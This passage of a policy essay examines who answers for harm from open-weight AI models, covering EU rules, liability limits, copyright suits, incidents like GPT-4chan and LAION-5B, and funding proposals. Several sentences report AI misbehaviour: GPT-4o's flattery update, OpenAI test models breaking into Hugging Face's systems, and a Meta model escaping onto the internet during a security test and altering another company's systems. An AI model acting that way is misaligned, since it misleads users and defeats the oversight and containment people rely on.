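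However, a free model might still count as monetised if its developer holds tokens whose value could rise with the model's success, because the Commission says that monetisation includes strategies other than charging a price. Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have ruled on this. Requiring people to hold tokens before they could use the model would be much closer to charging for access.

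Covenant may also fail to qualify for the exemption because its model cards have no section on limitations. To qualify, a provider must publish information on how to use the model, including at least its capabilities and limitations. If the Commission decides that Covenant's cards are not enough, Covenant would have to provide both kinds of documentation and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It could easily avoid the dispute by writing a page about the model's weaknesses.

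With the exemption, Covenant only has two duties left, which are to publish a summary of its training content on the Commission's template and to have a copyright policy. Lidin and colleagues have done some of the work for the summary by naming their datasets, and an early model card, *Covenant72B*, also identifies the main one, DCLM. The copyright policy may be harder because it has to respect website owners who have opted out of data mining, and other people collected DCLM's pages before Covenant used them.

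Neither duty would make Covenant test whether its model helps people build weapons.

### When the developer can't pay

Fines and damages encourage care only if the developer has something to lose. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People are judgment-proof if they can't pay what a court orders.

Suppose a developer has $1 million in assets and plans to release a model with a 2% chance of causing $100 million in harm. A safeguard would reduce that chance to 1%. Even if the developer must pay for any harm it causes, it can lose at most $1 million.

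Value of the safeguard to society: 1% × $100 million = $1 million

Value of the safeguard to the developer: 1% × $1 million = $10,000

A $50,000 safeguard would be well worth it for society, but a developer that thought only about money wouldn't buy it, because the developer bears 1% of the possible loss, the same share assumed earlier for the biology filter.

The incentive is somewhat stronger if courts make only careless developers pay. Installing the safeguard then removes the developer's entire liability, a 2% chance of losing $1 million, which has an expected cost of $20,000. The developer would now spend up to $20,000 on the safeguard, still far less than $1 million.

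A company with $100 million or more to lose would have the right incentive in this example, if victims could trace the harm to its model. Many companies have less. A start-up such as Arcee, which spent about half of its venture capital on one family of models, could go bankrupt long before it had paid for a disaster. Shavell also points out that people who can't pay have less reason to buy liability insurance, since it would mostly cover losses they would never have to bear.

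Volunteers are also protected by being hard to find. A victim would have trouble suing Covenant's miners, who use blockchain identities on the network and could live anywhere. Even if a court identified them, it would have to decide whether someone who contributed a few rounds of training was responsible for what the finished model did. The victim would do better to sue whoever ran the project, if that person or company could pay damages.

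Small organisations can also have too much to fear from the courts. Suppose a nonprofit with an income of $2 million a year has to spend $1 million a year defending itself. A two-year case would use up a full year's income even if the nonprofit won, and it might have to close before the judge ruled. Spending more on safeguards may not prevent this, because people can bring weak claims against careful developers too. The nonprofit can protect itself more reliably by publishing less.

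So a small nonprofit may worry too little about causing a disaster, because it could never pay the damages, and too much about a lawsuit it would probably win. A large company is less likely to misjudge either risk, since it has assets to protect and already pays lawyers.

The EU's product liability directive allows member states to set up schemes, preferably without using public revenue, to compensate victims when the liable party is insolvent or no longer exists. Such schemes would help victims recover some money, but they wouldn't give a developer with no assets any more reason to be careful.

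### Whom people have sued

Copyright is where a group with volunteer roots has ended up in court. At the end of 2020, EleutherAI released the Pile, a free collection of about 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, which it used to train GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia. One source was Books3, a set of about 197,000 books from a pirate library.

American law allows damages of at least $750 for each registered work that someone infringes, and up to $150,000 if the infringement is wilful.

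197,000 × $750 ≈ $148 million

The real figure would be lower, because many of the books wouldn't meet the registration rules. But even a tenth of it would be far more than a small research group could pay.

In October 2023 a group of authors, including the former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee, sued EleutherAI, Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg over Books3. EleutherAI had incorporated earlier that year, so there was an organisation to sue. The authors later dropped it from the case and continued against the companies. They may have had several reasons, but a small nonprofit had little money for them to win. Authors who sued Nvidia in 2024 described the Pile in their complaint but did not sue EleutherAI, which made it.

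Anthropic, which did have money, had downloaded Books3 and millions of books from two other pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books could be fair use, which American copyright law permits, but that this didn't excuse building a permanent library of pirated copies. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement covered books from the other two libraries but not Books3, so it didn't resolve what people who used the Pile might owe.

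In June 2025, EleutherAI and academic partners released a replacement, the Common Pile, which contains 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters on it, and these performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size. Those Llama models were already about two years old, but the result showed that a developer could train a reasonably good small model without using books it had no permission to copy.

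Companies also face lawsuits over safety. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

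None of the five defendants is a volunteer project, as one would expect in a case about the most advanced models. If the nonprofits win, a court can order five identifiable companies to stop work. An order against a pooled training run would have to cover its organiser, and perhaps every contributor with a copy of the weights.

### Care, secrecy or retreat

Legal exposure has made some projects, such as the Common Pile and Apertus, more careful about copyright. The Apertus team removed text from websites that had opted out, partly to respect European copyright law. The law isn't the only explanation, since people who work on open data often care about permission anyway, but both teams left out text they could easily have taken.

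There is less evidence that the law has made developers more careful about dangerous abilities. California's SB 53 now requires large companies to publish risk frameworks, but many already had them. SB 53 itself acknowledges that the major developers had adopted the practice voluntarily, and Meta published its framework months before the law passed. The law does make it harder for a company to drop or ignore its framework, which matters most when a release is urgent.

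Lawsuits seem to have made companies more secretive about their training data. In February 2023, Meta's paper on the first Llama listed Books3 among the training data. Five months later, its paper on Llama 2 described the training data only as a new mix of publicly available data. When EleutherAI released the Common Pile, Stella Biderman wrote that lawsuits had made companies much less open about their data without much changing where they got it. She said researchers at some companies had blamed lawsuits for preventing them from publishing work on data. Competition may explain part of the change at Meta, and some companies had become secretive before anyone sued them.

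The November lawsuit could similarly make companies more secretive about safety. If plaintiffs can use an executive's public warnings against the company, its lawyers will advise executives to give fewer. The EU's mandatory summaries of training content counter this kind of secrecy, but they cover only data, and companies can comply without naming every book.

Some developers have also withdrawn data or restricted their licences, though usually only to a limited extent. In August 2023 the website that hosted Books3 removed it after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group, but other copies survived. Meta's September 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that could process images gave no rights to people living in the EU or to companies based there. Meta had complained that European regulation was unpredictable, and the dispute at the time was mainly about personal data.

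The Commission's guidelines make that kind of withdrawal from the European market fairly easy. If a developer outside the EU explicitly excludes that market, a company that then builds the model into a product for Europeans becomes the provider instead. A volunteer group could exclude Europe by adding a sentence to its licence. The group would avoid the AI Act's paperwork, but the model would be no safer, and people in Europe would probably find a copy anyway.

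## Who answers when a released model causes harm

Courts have barely begun to consider harm from open-weight models, so past incidents are the best guide to what happens afterwards. Accountability for such harm requires someone who can explain what happened, someone who can correct the fault, an authority that can impose punishment, and someone who can compensate the victims.

The four don't always fall to the same party. A builder whose roof leaks may explain the mistake honestly but be unable to afford the repair, while his insurer pays for the damage but can't explain what went wrong. Punishment here means a fine, a court order or the loss of something valuable, such as a contract, but not public criticism.

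### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a model he called GPT-4chan. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that he had fine-tuned GPT-J, an early EleutherAI model, on more than 130 million posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racism. He then used the model to run bots on the same board, where they posed as people and wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days.

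Kilcher also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, where people soon criticized him. A user told him, "Someone is responsible for that content, and I think that someone is you" (KCramer, in *Decision to Post*). Kilcher replied in the same thread, asking for one concrete harm that people couldn't have done with GPT-J itself.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but said the company had decided to keep the model up on two conditions. The model's page and Kilcher's video had to warn people about its problems, and visitors could no longer try the model on the page. An employee later admitted that Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, and that it probably should have asked him to wait.

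The critics got their explanations, but the problem was harder to correct. Hugging Face hurriedly built a feature to restrict access, then blocked the model completely. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient, an online AI magazine, and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

Hundreds of AI researchers signed a statement condemning what Kilcher had done, but nobody appears to have fined or sued him. EleutherAI had no legal grounds to object, because GPT-J's licence allowed nearly any use.

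Even the victims are hard to identify. Kilcher argued that people on that board expected bots and foul language. One critic compared this to a polluter asking to see the particular case of lung cancer that his smoke had caused. The comparison is good because a real harm can be spread so thinly that no single person could claim compensation for it.

### LAION's image dataset

LAION, a German nonprofit that grew out of a volunteer group, is best known for LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

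In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them, according to the technology news site 404 Media. LAION withdrew the dataset on the day of the report and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

The cleaning took eight months (LAION, 2024). Child-protection groups in Britain and Canada keep lists of hashes, short codes that identify a file without showing what is in it. LAION compared its entries with about 16 million of these codes, plus others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links without opening any pictures. Many of those links were probably dead already.

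People with old copies could compare them with the new version and delete any entries it left out. The new version also left out tens of millions of harmless entries, so people couldn't tell from the comparison which links were illegal.

LAION said it took "full accountability" for what it published, and its detailed account supports that insofar as accountability means giving an explanation. It also said a nonprofit with limited resources couldn't clean up the web by itself. It complained that it first heard of the findings from a journalist the day before the report came out, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. If that is right, LAION could have withdrawn the links sooner had Stanford told it earlier.

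But LAION couldn't correct the models that other people had already trained. Thiel praised the cleaned dataset and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that one of them, an old version of Stable Diffusion, stayed on Hugging Face until August 2024. The American company Runway removed it a few days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still there, and said it had already planned to retire the model.

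The children in the pictures were the main victims. LAION doesn't appear to have paid them or faced a penalty, and it would have had little money to pay with.

### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta's Llama licence prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used Llama (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Six researchers, some from institutes under the army's leading research body, had fine-tuned an early Llama model on 100,000 military dialogues to create ChatBIT, which was meant to gather intelligence and help with operational decisions.

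Nobody outside China knows whether the army ever used ChatBIT. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT's developers could have achieved much with so little data. The case is still useful because people Meta could name clearly breached its licence.

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It could do little more, because the researchers already had the weights and suing a foreign army's research institutes would have been close to hopeless. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) calls licence terms like Meta's "paper tigers". China's defence ministry and the researchers' institutions didn't reply to Reuters.

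Meta's money and lawyers made no difference, because someone else was misusing the model. Meta might never have heard of ChatBIT if the researchers hadn't published a paper about it.

A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that the US government and its contractors could use Llama for national security. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the licence still banned military use. Meta had written the rule and could waive it for users it approved of. A licence therefore protects the public only while the developer wants what the public wants, and only against people a court can reach.

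### A fault OpenAI could undo

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users was the easiest of these problems to correct. OpenAI restored the old version within days, and users didn't have to do anything, because the model ran on OpenAI's servers.

Suppose somebody had found the same fault in the open-weight gpt-oss-120b three months after its release. Casper and colleagues report three million downloads a month, so there could have been about nine million downloads by then. Many would have been automated systems fetching the same file again, and OpenAI couldn't have told which copies were in use.

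OpenAI made both models, so the comparison isolates the effect of publishing the weights. In both cases the company could explain the fault, and a court could fine it or make it pay damages. But once it publishes the weights, it can no longer correct every copy.

Publishing a model's weights may also make compensation harder to get. In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. He died before the April update, so the case isn't about that fault. His parents knew whom to sue, but if he had been using an altered copy of gpt-oss on another company's website, they would first have had to find out which model it was, who had changed it and how.

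### Image tools on Hugging Face

An incident from July 2026 concerns a host more than a developer. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, investigated image-editing tools among Hugging Face's Spaces, which are apps visitors can use on the site. These tools are not language models.

AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found that 73% of the monitored requests were sexual, and that 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person.

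0.73 × 0.83 ≈ 0.61

About six in ten requests were attempts to make sexual images of someone, nearly always a woman. Some targeted children. Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of moderation. Seven of nine tools produced fake nudes without any attempt to bypass safeguards, according to the OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

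Two days later a US senator wrote to Hugging Face to ask how it reviewed such tools before the public could use them (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Regulators in the EU and Britain were also taking an interest. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) draw no legal conclusions in their AI Forensics report, and it is still unclear whether anyone will face a penalty or compensate the people in the pictures.

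The table shows who could realistically have provided each part of accountability. It includes gpt-oss as a hypothetical case.

| Case | Explain | Correct | Face punishment | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | Kilcher and Hugging Face; both did | Hugging Face, for its own copy | Kilcher | Kilcher, if anyone could prove harm |
| LAION-5B | LAION; it did | LAION, for the dataset but not for models trained on it | LAION | LAION, out of very little money |
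| ChatBIT | Meta, in part; the Chinese institutions didn't reply | Only the people who built it | Nobody | Nobody |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | OpenAI, for everyone | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss with the same fault | OpenAI | OpenAI, for people who update | OpenAI | OpenAI, if victims could trace the harm to it |
| Image tools (2026) | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, for tools on its site | Hugging Face or the uploaders | Hugging Face or the uploaders |

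The last two columns are mostly hypothetical. No authority seems to have fined anyone over these incidents, and no victim seems to have received money.

### From developer to deployer

Up to four parties can be involved when an open model causes harm. The base developer pretrains the model, and a modifier may fine-tune it or remove its safeguards. A host distributes the files, and a deployer runs the model and decides what to do with its output. Casper and colleagues note that open models often pass between many parties in several countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable.

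Kilcher was easy to hold to account because he both modified and deployed the model, and used his own name. It is harder to hold anyone to account in a case from October 2026. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, which its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks. The uploader used a pseudonym, and anyone who attacked a company with the model would presumably hide their identity too.

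All four parties could avoid responsibility. Z.AI could say that the uploader removed the model's safeguards, and the uploader could say that the model is only a tool. Hugging Face could point out that it took the model down, and the attacker can't be found.

It seems fairest to hold each party responsible for what it could have prevented. Z.AI couldn't choose who altered GLM-5.3, but it could foresee that somebody would. Before release, it also decided how much the model learned about breaking into software. When Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September, the model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions.

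The deployer has the most direct control because it can restore a filter, watch for abuse and switch the model off. A hospital or bank that runs an open model is usually easy to find and can afford to pay for its mistakes. A criminal who runs one has the same control but won't use it to prevent harm, so people keep turning to the host.

### What a hosting platform can and can't do

A host has much more power over a model it runs than over one it only stores. Hugging Face can shut down a Space, which is an app hosted on its site, but deleting stored weights only prevents further downloads from that address.

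It can also take milder steps, such as requiring warnings, or making users accept a licence and give their contact details before they download the model. The licence step also makes it easier for the developer to argue that users agreed to the terms.

Moving a model to another site is easy. In 2025 users uploaded more than 5,000 image models of real people to Hugging Face after another site, Civitai, had banned the models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had acted under pressure from payment processors, which suggests that they can influence a site faster than a court can.

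Hosts also have trouble deciding what to remove. Hugging Face had no content policy when Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan. It now has one, which bans models designed to break into computers. But in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, and a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for crime. Some researchers and some people who test their own company's defences need models that don't refuse requests.

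Hugging Face removed the GLM-5.3 version that openly advertised its purpose but left similar models up. It didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated them differently. If Hugging Face bases removals on a model's description, an uploader can keep the same weights online by being less open about their purpose.

In July 2025 Hugging Face removed some deepfake models after journalists sent it the links, but left up others described in the same article (Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). Checking every model would be expensive, since the site holds well over a million and someone may have to run a model to find out what it does.

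Hosts can also remove too much. A host that enforces every licence on its site will sometimes enforce a rule that no democratic government would pass. In 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, citing the underlying software's licence, which prohibited political use. Gorwa and Veale report that GitHub, a site for sharing code, had received similar requests from the Chinese authorities and apparently refused to remove everything worldwide. They point out that political satire is legitimate speech in many countries.

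In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open to everyone (Taha (2026), in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). If the deal closes, Nvidia could pay for far more moderation and far larger damages than Hugging Face can. It would also decide which of its competitors' models to remove, while publishing models of its own.

### An address or an open record

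Some people think companies are more accountable than volunteers because companies can be located and have assets. The argument is strong when it comes to punishment and compensation. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion for using pirated books, while LAION could never have paid a comparable sum to the children pictured in its dataset.

An address also gives people somewhere to send questions, as the senator did. In July 2026, OpenAI said publicly that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

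But a company can ignore a question, and outsiders often can't check its answer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that Meta released its most advanced Llama models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. It adds that nobody outside such companies can verify whether the frameworks work, or even whether the companies follow them.

Supporters of fully open projects argue that these projects are more accountable because anyone can inspect their data and decisions. In LAION's case, openness did help with explanation, because it let Thiel search LAION-5B. A company that had privately collected the same links might have trained on the same pictures without any outsider finding out. Openness also helped with correction, since anyone with an old copy could clean it without LAION's help.

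Still, public files help expose problems only if somebody examines them, and LAION-5B had been public for more than a year before Stanford's report. Inspecting a project's files also doesn't necessarily reveal how it made its decisions. Participants at a workshop on open-source software warned that visible code can mislead people into thinking they understand a community's choices, many of which depend on relationships and never appear in the code (Sharma, Bock and colleagues, 2025, *Accountability in Open Source Software Ecosystems*). For instance, Bittensor's public blockchain didn't settle who really controlled the network when Covenant left it.

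Releasing a model openly does not compensate the people it harms. Many open-source licences disclaim all responsibility, and Sharma and colleagues describe what remains as a weak expectation that the product should basically work. That may be enough for a programmer who finds a bug, but it does not help someone whose face appears in a fake nude.

So the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. A company's assets matter most for punishment and compensation, while open data and records matter most for explaining what happened and letting other people make corrections. A company can therefore pay for a disaster without ever properly explaining it, and a volunteer project that could never afford compensation can still explain one very well.

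A developer can be both open to inspection and easy to identify. Ai2, for example, publishes Olmo's training text, so a critic could search it, and is a registered organisation with a large income, so a victim would know whom to sue. The pseudonymous uploader of the altered GLM-5.3 offers neither open data nor a known party to sue, and the same would be true if volunteers had built the original model.

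## Proposals for who should pay

Volunteers usually can't pay for the harm their models cause, and many can't afford to prevent it. Companies can often afford prevention but have little financial reason to protect strangers. Most proposals therefore use outside money or change what developers gain by being careful.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would decide | Effect on a company | Effect on a nonprofit | Effect on a dispersed volunteer run |
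|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Taxpayers | Public bodies and the institutions they fund | Free models to build on, but also a subsidised rival | Steadier income | Computing and staff, if somebody can sign for the grant |
| Industry consortium | Member companies | The members | A cheap share in a model it can influence | Perhaps a contract to do the work | A better free model to start from |
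| Antitrust safe harbour | The labs that use it | Congress and independent evaluators | Legal room to cooperate with rivals | More open models to study | More open models to adapt |
| Free public testing | Taxpayers | The institute chooses the tests | A small saving | Experts it couldn't hire | The same, if the organiser asks in time |
| Staged release | The developer | The developer or a regulator | Some delay | Delay and the cost of running the model | Unworkable if contributors hold full copies |
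| Duties on hosts and computing suppliers | Hosts and suppliers, then their customers | Governments | Manageable for large hosts | Fewer places to publish | Harder to rent chips |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer | Insurers | Some cover at a price | Perhaps no affordable cover | Nobody to insure |
| Levy | Large developers | Whoever collects the money | A new cost | Possible grants | Possible grants |

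### Public funding

Tan and colleagues want public money to support a model throughout its life. Governments already lend supercomputers for pretraining, but somebody also has to pay for post-training, data and the machines that run the finished model. The money would go to institutions that answer to the public, such as universities, national laboratories and nonprofits. They don't name a sum, but they would start by redirecting what governments already spend on buying AI.

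Paying to run the model would also help keep its filters and monitoring switched on. The nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility already uses donated computing from several countries to offer public models for free, and it is the main service for Apertus. A public funder could also require developers to admit auditors. Tan and colleagues describe a proposed four-level scale for audits, from limited outside testing at level 1 to checks strong enough to support an international treaty at level 4. Most private audits are now at level 1, but Tan and colleagues think public projects could start at level 3 or 4.

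Europe's record with public funding is mixed. Public computing grants produced separate models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian, but dividing the money left no project with enough computing for a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, is meant to fix this. It has more than 10 million GPU-hours on four European supercomputers, compared with the 6 million that Apertus 70B took. So far it has released mostly small models, which Tan and colleagues call unremarkable in quality next to Qwen or DeepSeek. One of these researchers receives OpenEuroLLM money, which makes the assessment more convincing.

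Publicly supported models can still become popular. LAION used public supercomputers to train CLAP, which connects language with sound, and people downloaded it 14 million times a month in early 2026. But Ai2's Olmo 3 7B had only 170,000 downloads a month, compared with 6 million for a Meta model of similar size.

A government that pays for a model might also want to control what it says, or give the money to its friends. Tan and colleagues accept that public projects can be slow and vulnerable to capture, but answer that good public institutions produced GPS and the Hubble telescope. A better reply is that funding and control can be separate. The French state paid for BLOOM's computing without running the project, and researchers decided what to release from Apertus. But these are only two cases, and neither model was powerful enough for a government to care much about it.

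### An industry consortium

In Interconnects, Lambert proposes that companies that depend on open models share the cost of training them. He thinks many would pay a tenth of the cost of a frontier model, or a fiftieth if enough joined. For a billion-dollar model, that would be $100 million or $20 million each. In return, members could influence choices such as the model's size and get early access to build their own tools.

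But once the weights are public, companies that paid nothing get the same model, so members are paying for influence and a head start. A reader who commented on Lambert's post also predicted that members would keep their best ideas to themselves and compete by adding private improvements to the shared model. A consortium might survive this, since companies already compete with products built on shared open-source software. Lambert says his instinct is that a consortium will fail, because training a good model requires one team to concentrate on its own needs, but he expects companies to form one anyway when they run out of alternatives.

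A consortium would have enough money for safety work, but its members would probably spend it first on faults that annoy their own customers. Safeguards against biological weapons would still get built only if somebody insisted on them. Volunteers could build on the consortium's work, but they would have no vote unless the members gave them one.

Cooperation between rivals can also break competition law. American courts treat price fixing as illegal in itself, but they judge most agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes an earlier safety collaboration between laboratories that covered only public models, possibly because its members feared scrutiny if they shared unreleased ones. Felstead (2025) argues that such fears may deter companies from testing models together and pooling resources, even when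 everyone would benefit.

### The 2026 debate in Washington

Some American officials instead wanted to restrict open models. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The White House also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked both plans.

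Kimi K3 revived the idea in July 2026. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating how far to intervene, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The options included sanctions and trade bans. Supporters of restrictions worried about cyberattacks, hidden flaws in Chinese models and the theft of American research through distillation.

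David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition." The industry letter that Jensen Huang shared, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace. Its signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing. By early August, 235 companies had signed the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

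Anthropic, which hadn't signed, published its own statement saying that it had never advocated a ban, but that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing." It also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and large-scale distillation. The programmer Xe Iaso (2026) quoted the statement in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* and thought it amounted to a ban. Masnick (2026), founder of the technology blog Techdirt, made a similar complaint.

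Whether they are right depends on what a model has to do to pass. Every open-weight model will fail if it must have safeguards that nobody can remove, but many will pass if they only have to be too weak to give serious help with an attack. OpenAI ran a test of the second kind on gpt-oss and then published the weights. The phrase "sufficiently capable" would also exempt most volunteer projects, at least for now.

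On 4 August, the Trump administration showed companies a framework under which they can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, but it states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

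Officials told companies at the same meeting that they might extend the framework to open models (Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*). An article in Tech Policy Press urged them to do so, citing Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version, and the article argued that publishing weights was no reason to test a model less. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warned that rules penalising open models would favour companies with closed models in the US and let other countries lead in open ones.

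The debate then moved to Congress. On 1 September, a House subcommittee passed a bill that would have the Commerce Department promote American open models and publish assessments of leading open models from hostile countries (*Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory testing and independent assessment based on what a model can do (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to protect access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges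 lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### A safe harbour from competition law

A safe harbour protects companies from legal penalties if they meet certain conditions. Closed-model companies have asked Congress for one so that they can cooperate against threats such as distillation without breaking competition law. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes granting the safe harbour but requiring labs that use it to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. The models would first have to pass independent risk evaluations.

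The labs would pay by giving up some revenue, and the public would get American models to build on. A volunteer group would gain nothing from relief under competition law because it is unlikely to have broken that law. But it could adapt a published model that had already been through a serious evaluation, which might help it more than a small grant.

A lab could technically satisfy the terms by publishing an outdated, harmless model. The word "capable" is supposed to prevent this, but somebody would have to define it and keep raising the standard. A fixed schedule also puts pressure on the evaluators, because if they fail a model, the lab misses a release and perhaps loses legal protection. The proposal rightly requires evaluation before publication. It would work best if labs couldn't choose or dismiss their own evaluators.

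Congress could instead protect developers from damages if they took specified safety steps. That would help a small nonprofit that fears lawsuits, but it would do little for a group with no assets. It would also encourage developers to focus on completing the listed steps rather than making their models safe. A list from 2024 might have required refusal training but not tests of altered versions, so a developer could have followed it and still published a model whose safeguards users could remove in an afternoon.

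### Free testing

Public institutes already test some open models, but mostly after release. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended in 2024 that the government set criteria for deciding which models need testing before their weights are published. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a June 2026 House draft would have NIST and the Energy Department set up centres for evaluating AI models and hold a public hackathon to find the models' weaknesses.

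Under August's voluntary framework, the government reviews only closed models before release. The companies that make closed models can generally pay for their own experts, but a nonprofit or volunteer project with an open model often can't. Exempting open models spared their developers a burden but also denied them help that some need.

If tests were compulsory, only large companies might be able to afford to comply. Free testing would mostly solve this problem, as long as the institute has enough staff and doesn't keep small projects waiting for months. Results also need to reach somebody who can act on them. In a run like Covenant's, testing has to cover intermediate versions, because by the end it would be too late to withhold the model.

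### Staged release

Özcan and colleagues, who work at a think tank in Brussels, want developers to open models gradually rather than choose between open and closed. Developers would open a model further only as evidence accumulates that its risks are manageable, and safety institutes would help set the thresholds. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article in Transformer, suggests that developers might eventually give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users.

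The start-up Thinking Machines has adopted a version of this. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes safety tests, staged releases, support for defenders, and research into whether a developer can remove dangerous abilities without making a model less intelligent. The company pays for this work and decides when to go further.

A nonprofit could run a small trial for about $35,000, enough to rent eight chips at $2 an hour each for 90 days, plus the time of whoever read the reports. Volunteers training a model together would need a system like Agora, because otherwise any contributor could end the trial by publishing a complete copy of the model. Such a system would give the organiser more power over the model, which some contributors joined to avoid.

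Delaying a release also achieves less when a rival publishes a similar model in the meantime. The delay can still be useful if the developer spends it helping defenders prepare, because the defenders will face the rival's model too.

### Duties on hosts and computing suppliers

The executive order that the White House considered in 2025 would have made companies that host Chinese models pay for the models' failures. One practical advantage is that hosts such as Amazon and Microsoft are much easier to find than an anonymous uploader. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

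No host can guarantee that a model is secure, however, and only the largest could survive the liability if they were wrong. The Manhattan Institute points out that competition between big cloud companies and specialist hosts keeps the price of using open models close to the cost of the computing. Unlimited liability would drive out many of the specialists and raise that price. A narrower duty would be fairer, such as requiring hosts to keep a developer's filter on by default and respond to reports within a few days, both of which a small company can manage.

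Governments could also make cloud companies check who rents large numbers of chips. This might miss training runs that pool chips from many contributors. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.75 × 10^23 FLOP, and each round used updates from about 17 contributors.

4.75 × 10^23 ÷ 17 ≈ 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP each

That is less than a third of the EU's lowest threshold, so each contributor would have looked like an ordinary customer. Contributors could also rent from providers in a country without the rule, or use their own machines, as Pluralis's contributors did. A duty on the organiser is more promising, because every large run so far has had an organiser.

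Users can get around restrictions too. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* noted that an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce once people had downloaded the weights. Duties on hosts would still be useful, because most customers would rather use a legal service than run a huge model themselves, but these duties would affect ordinary use far more than determined misuse.

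### Insurance or a levy

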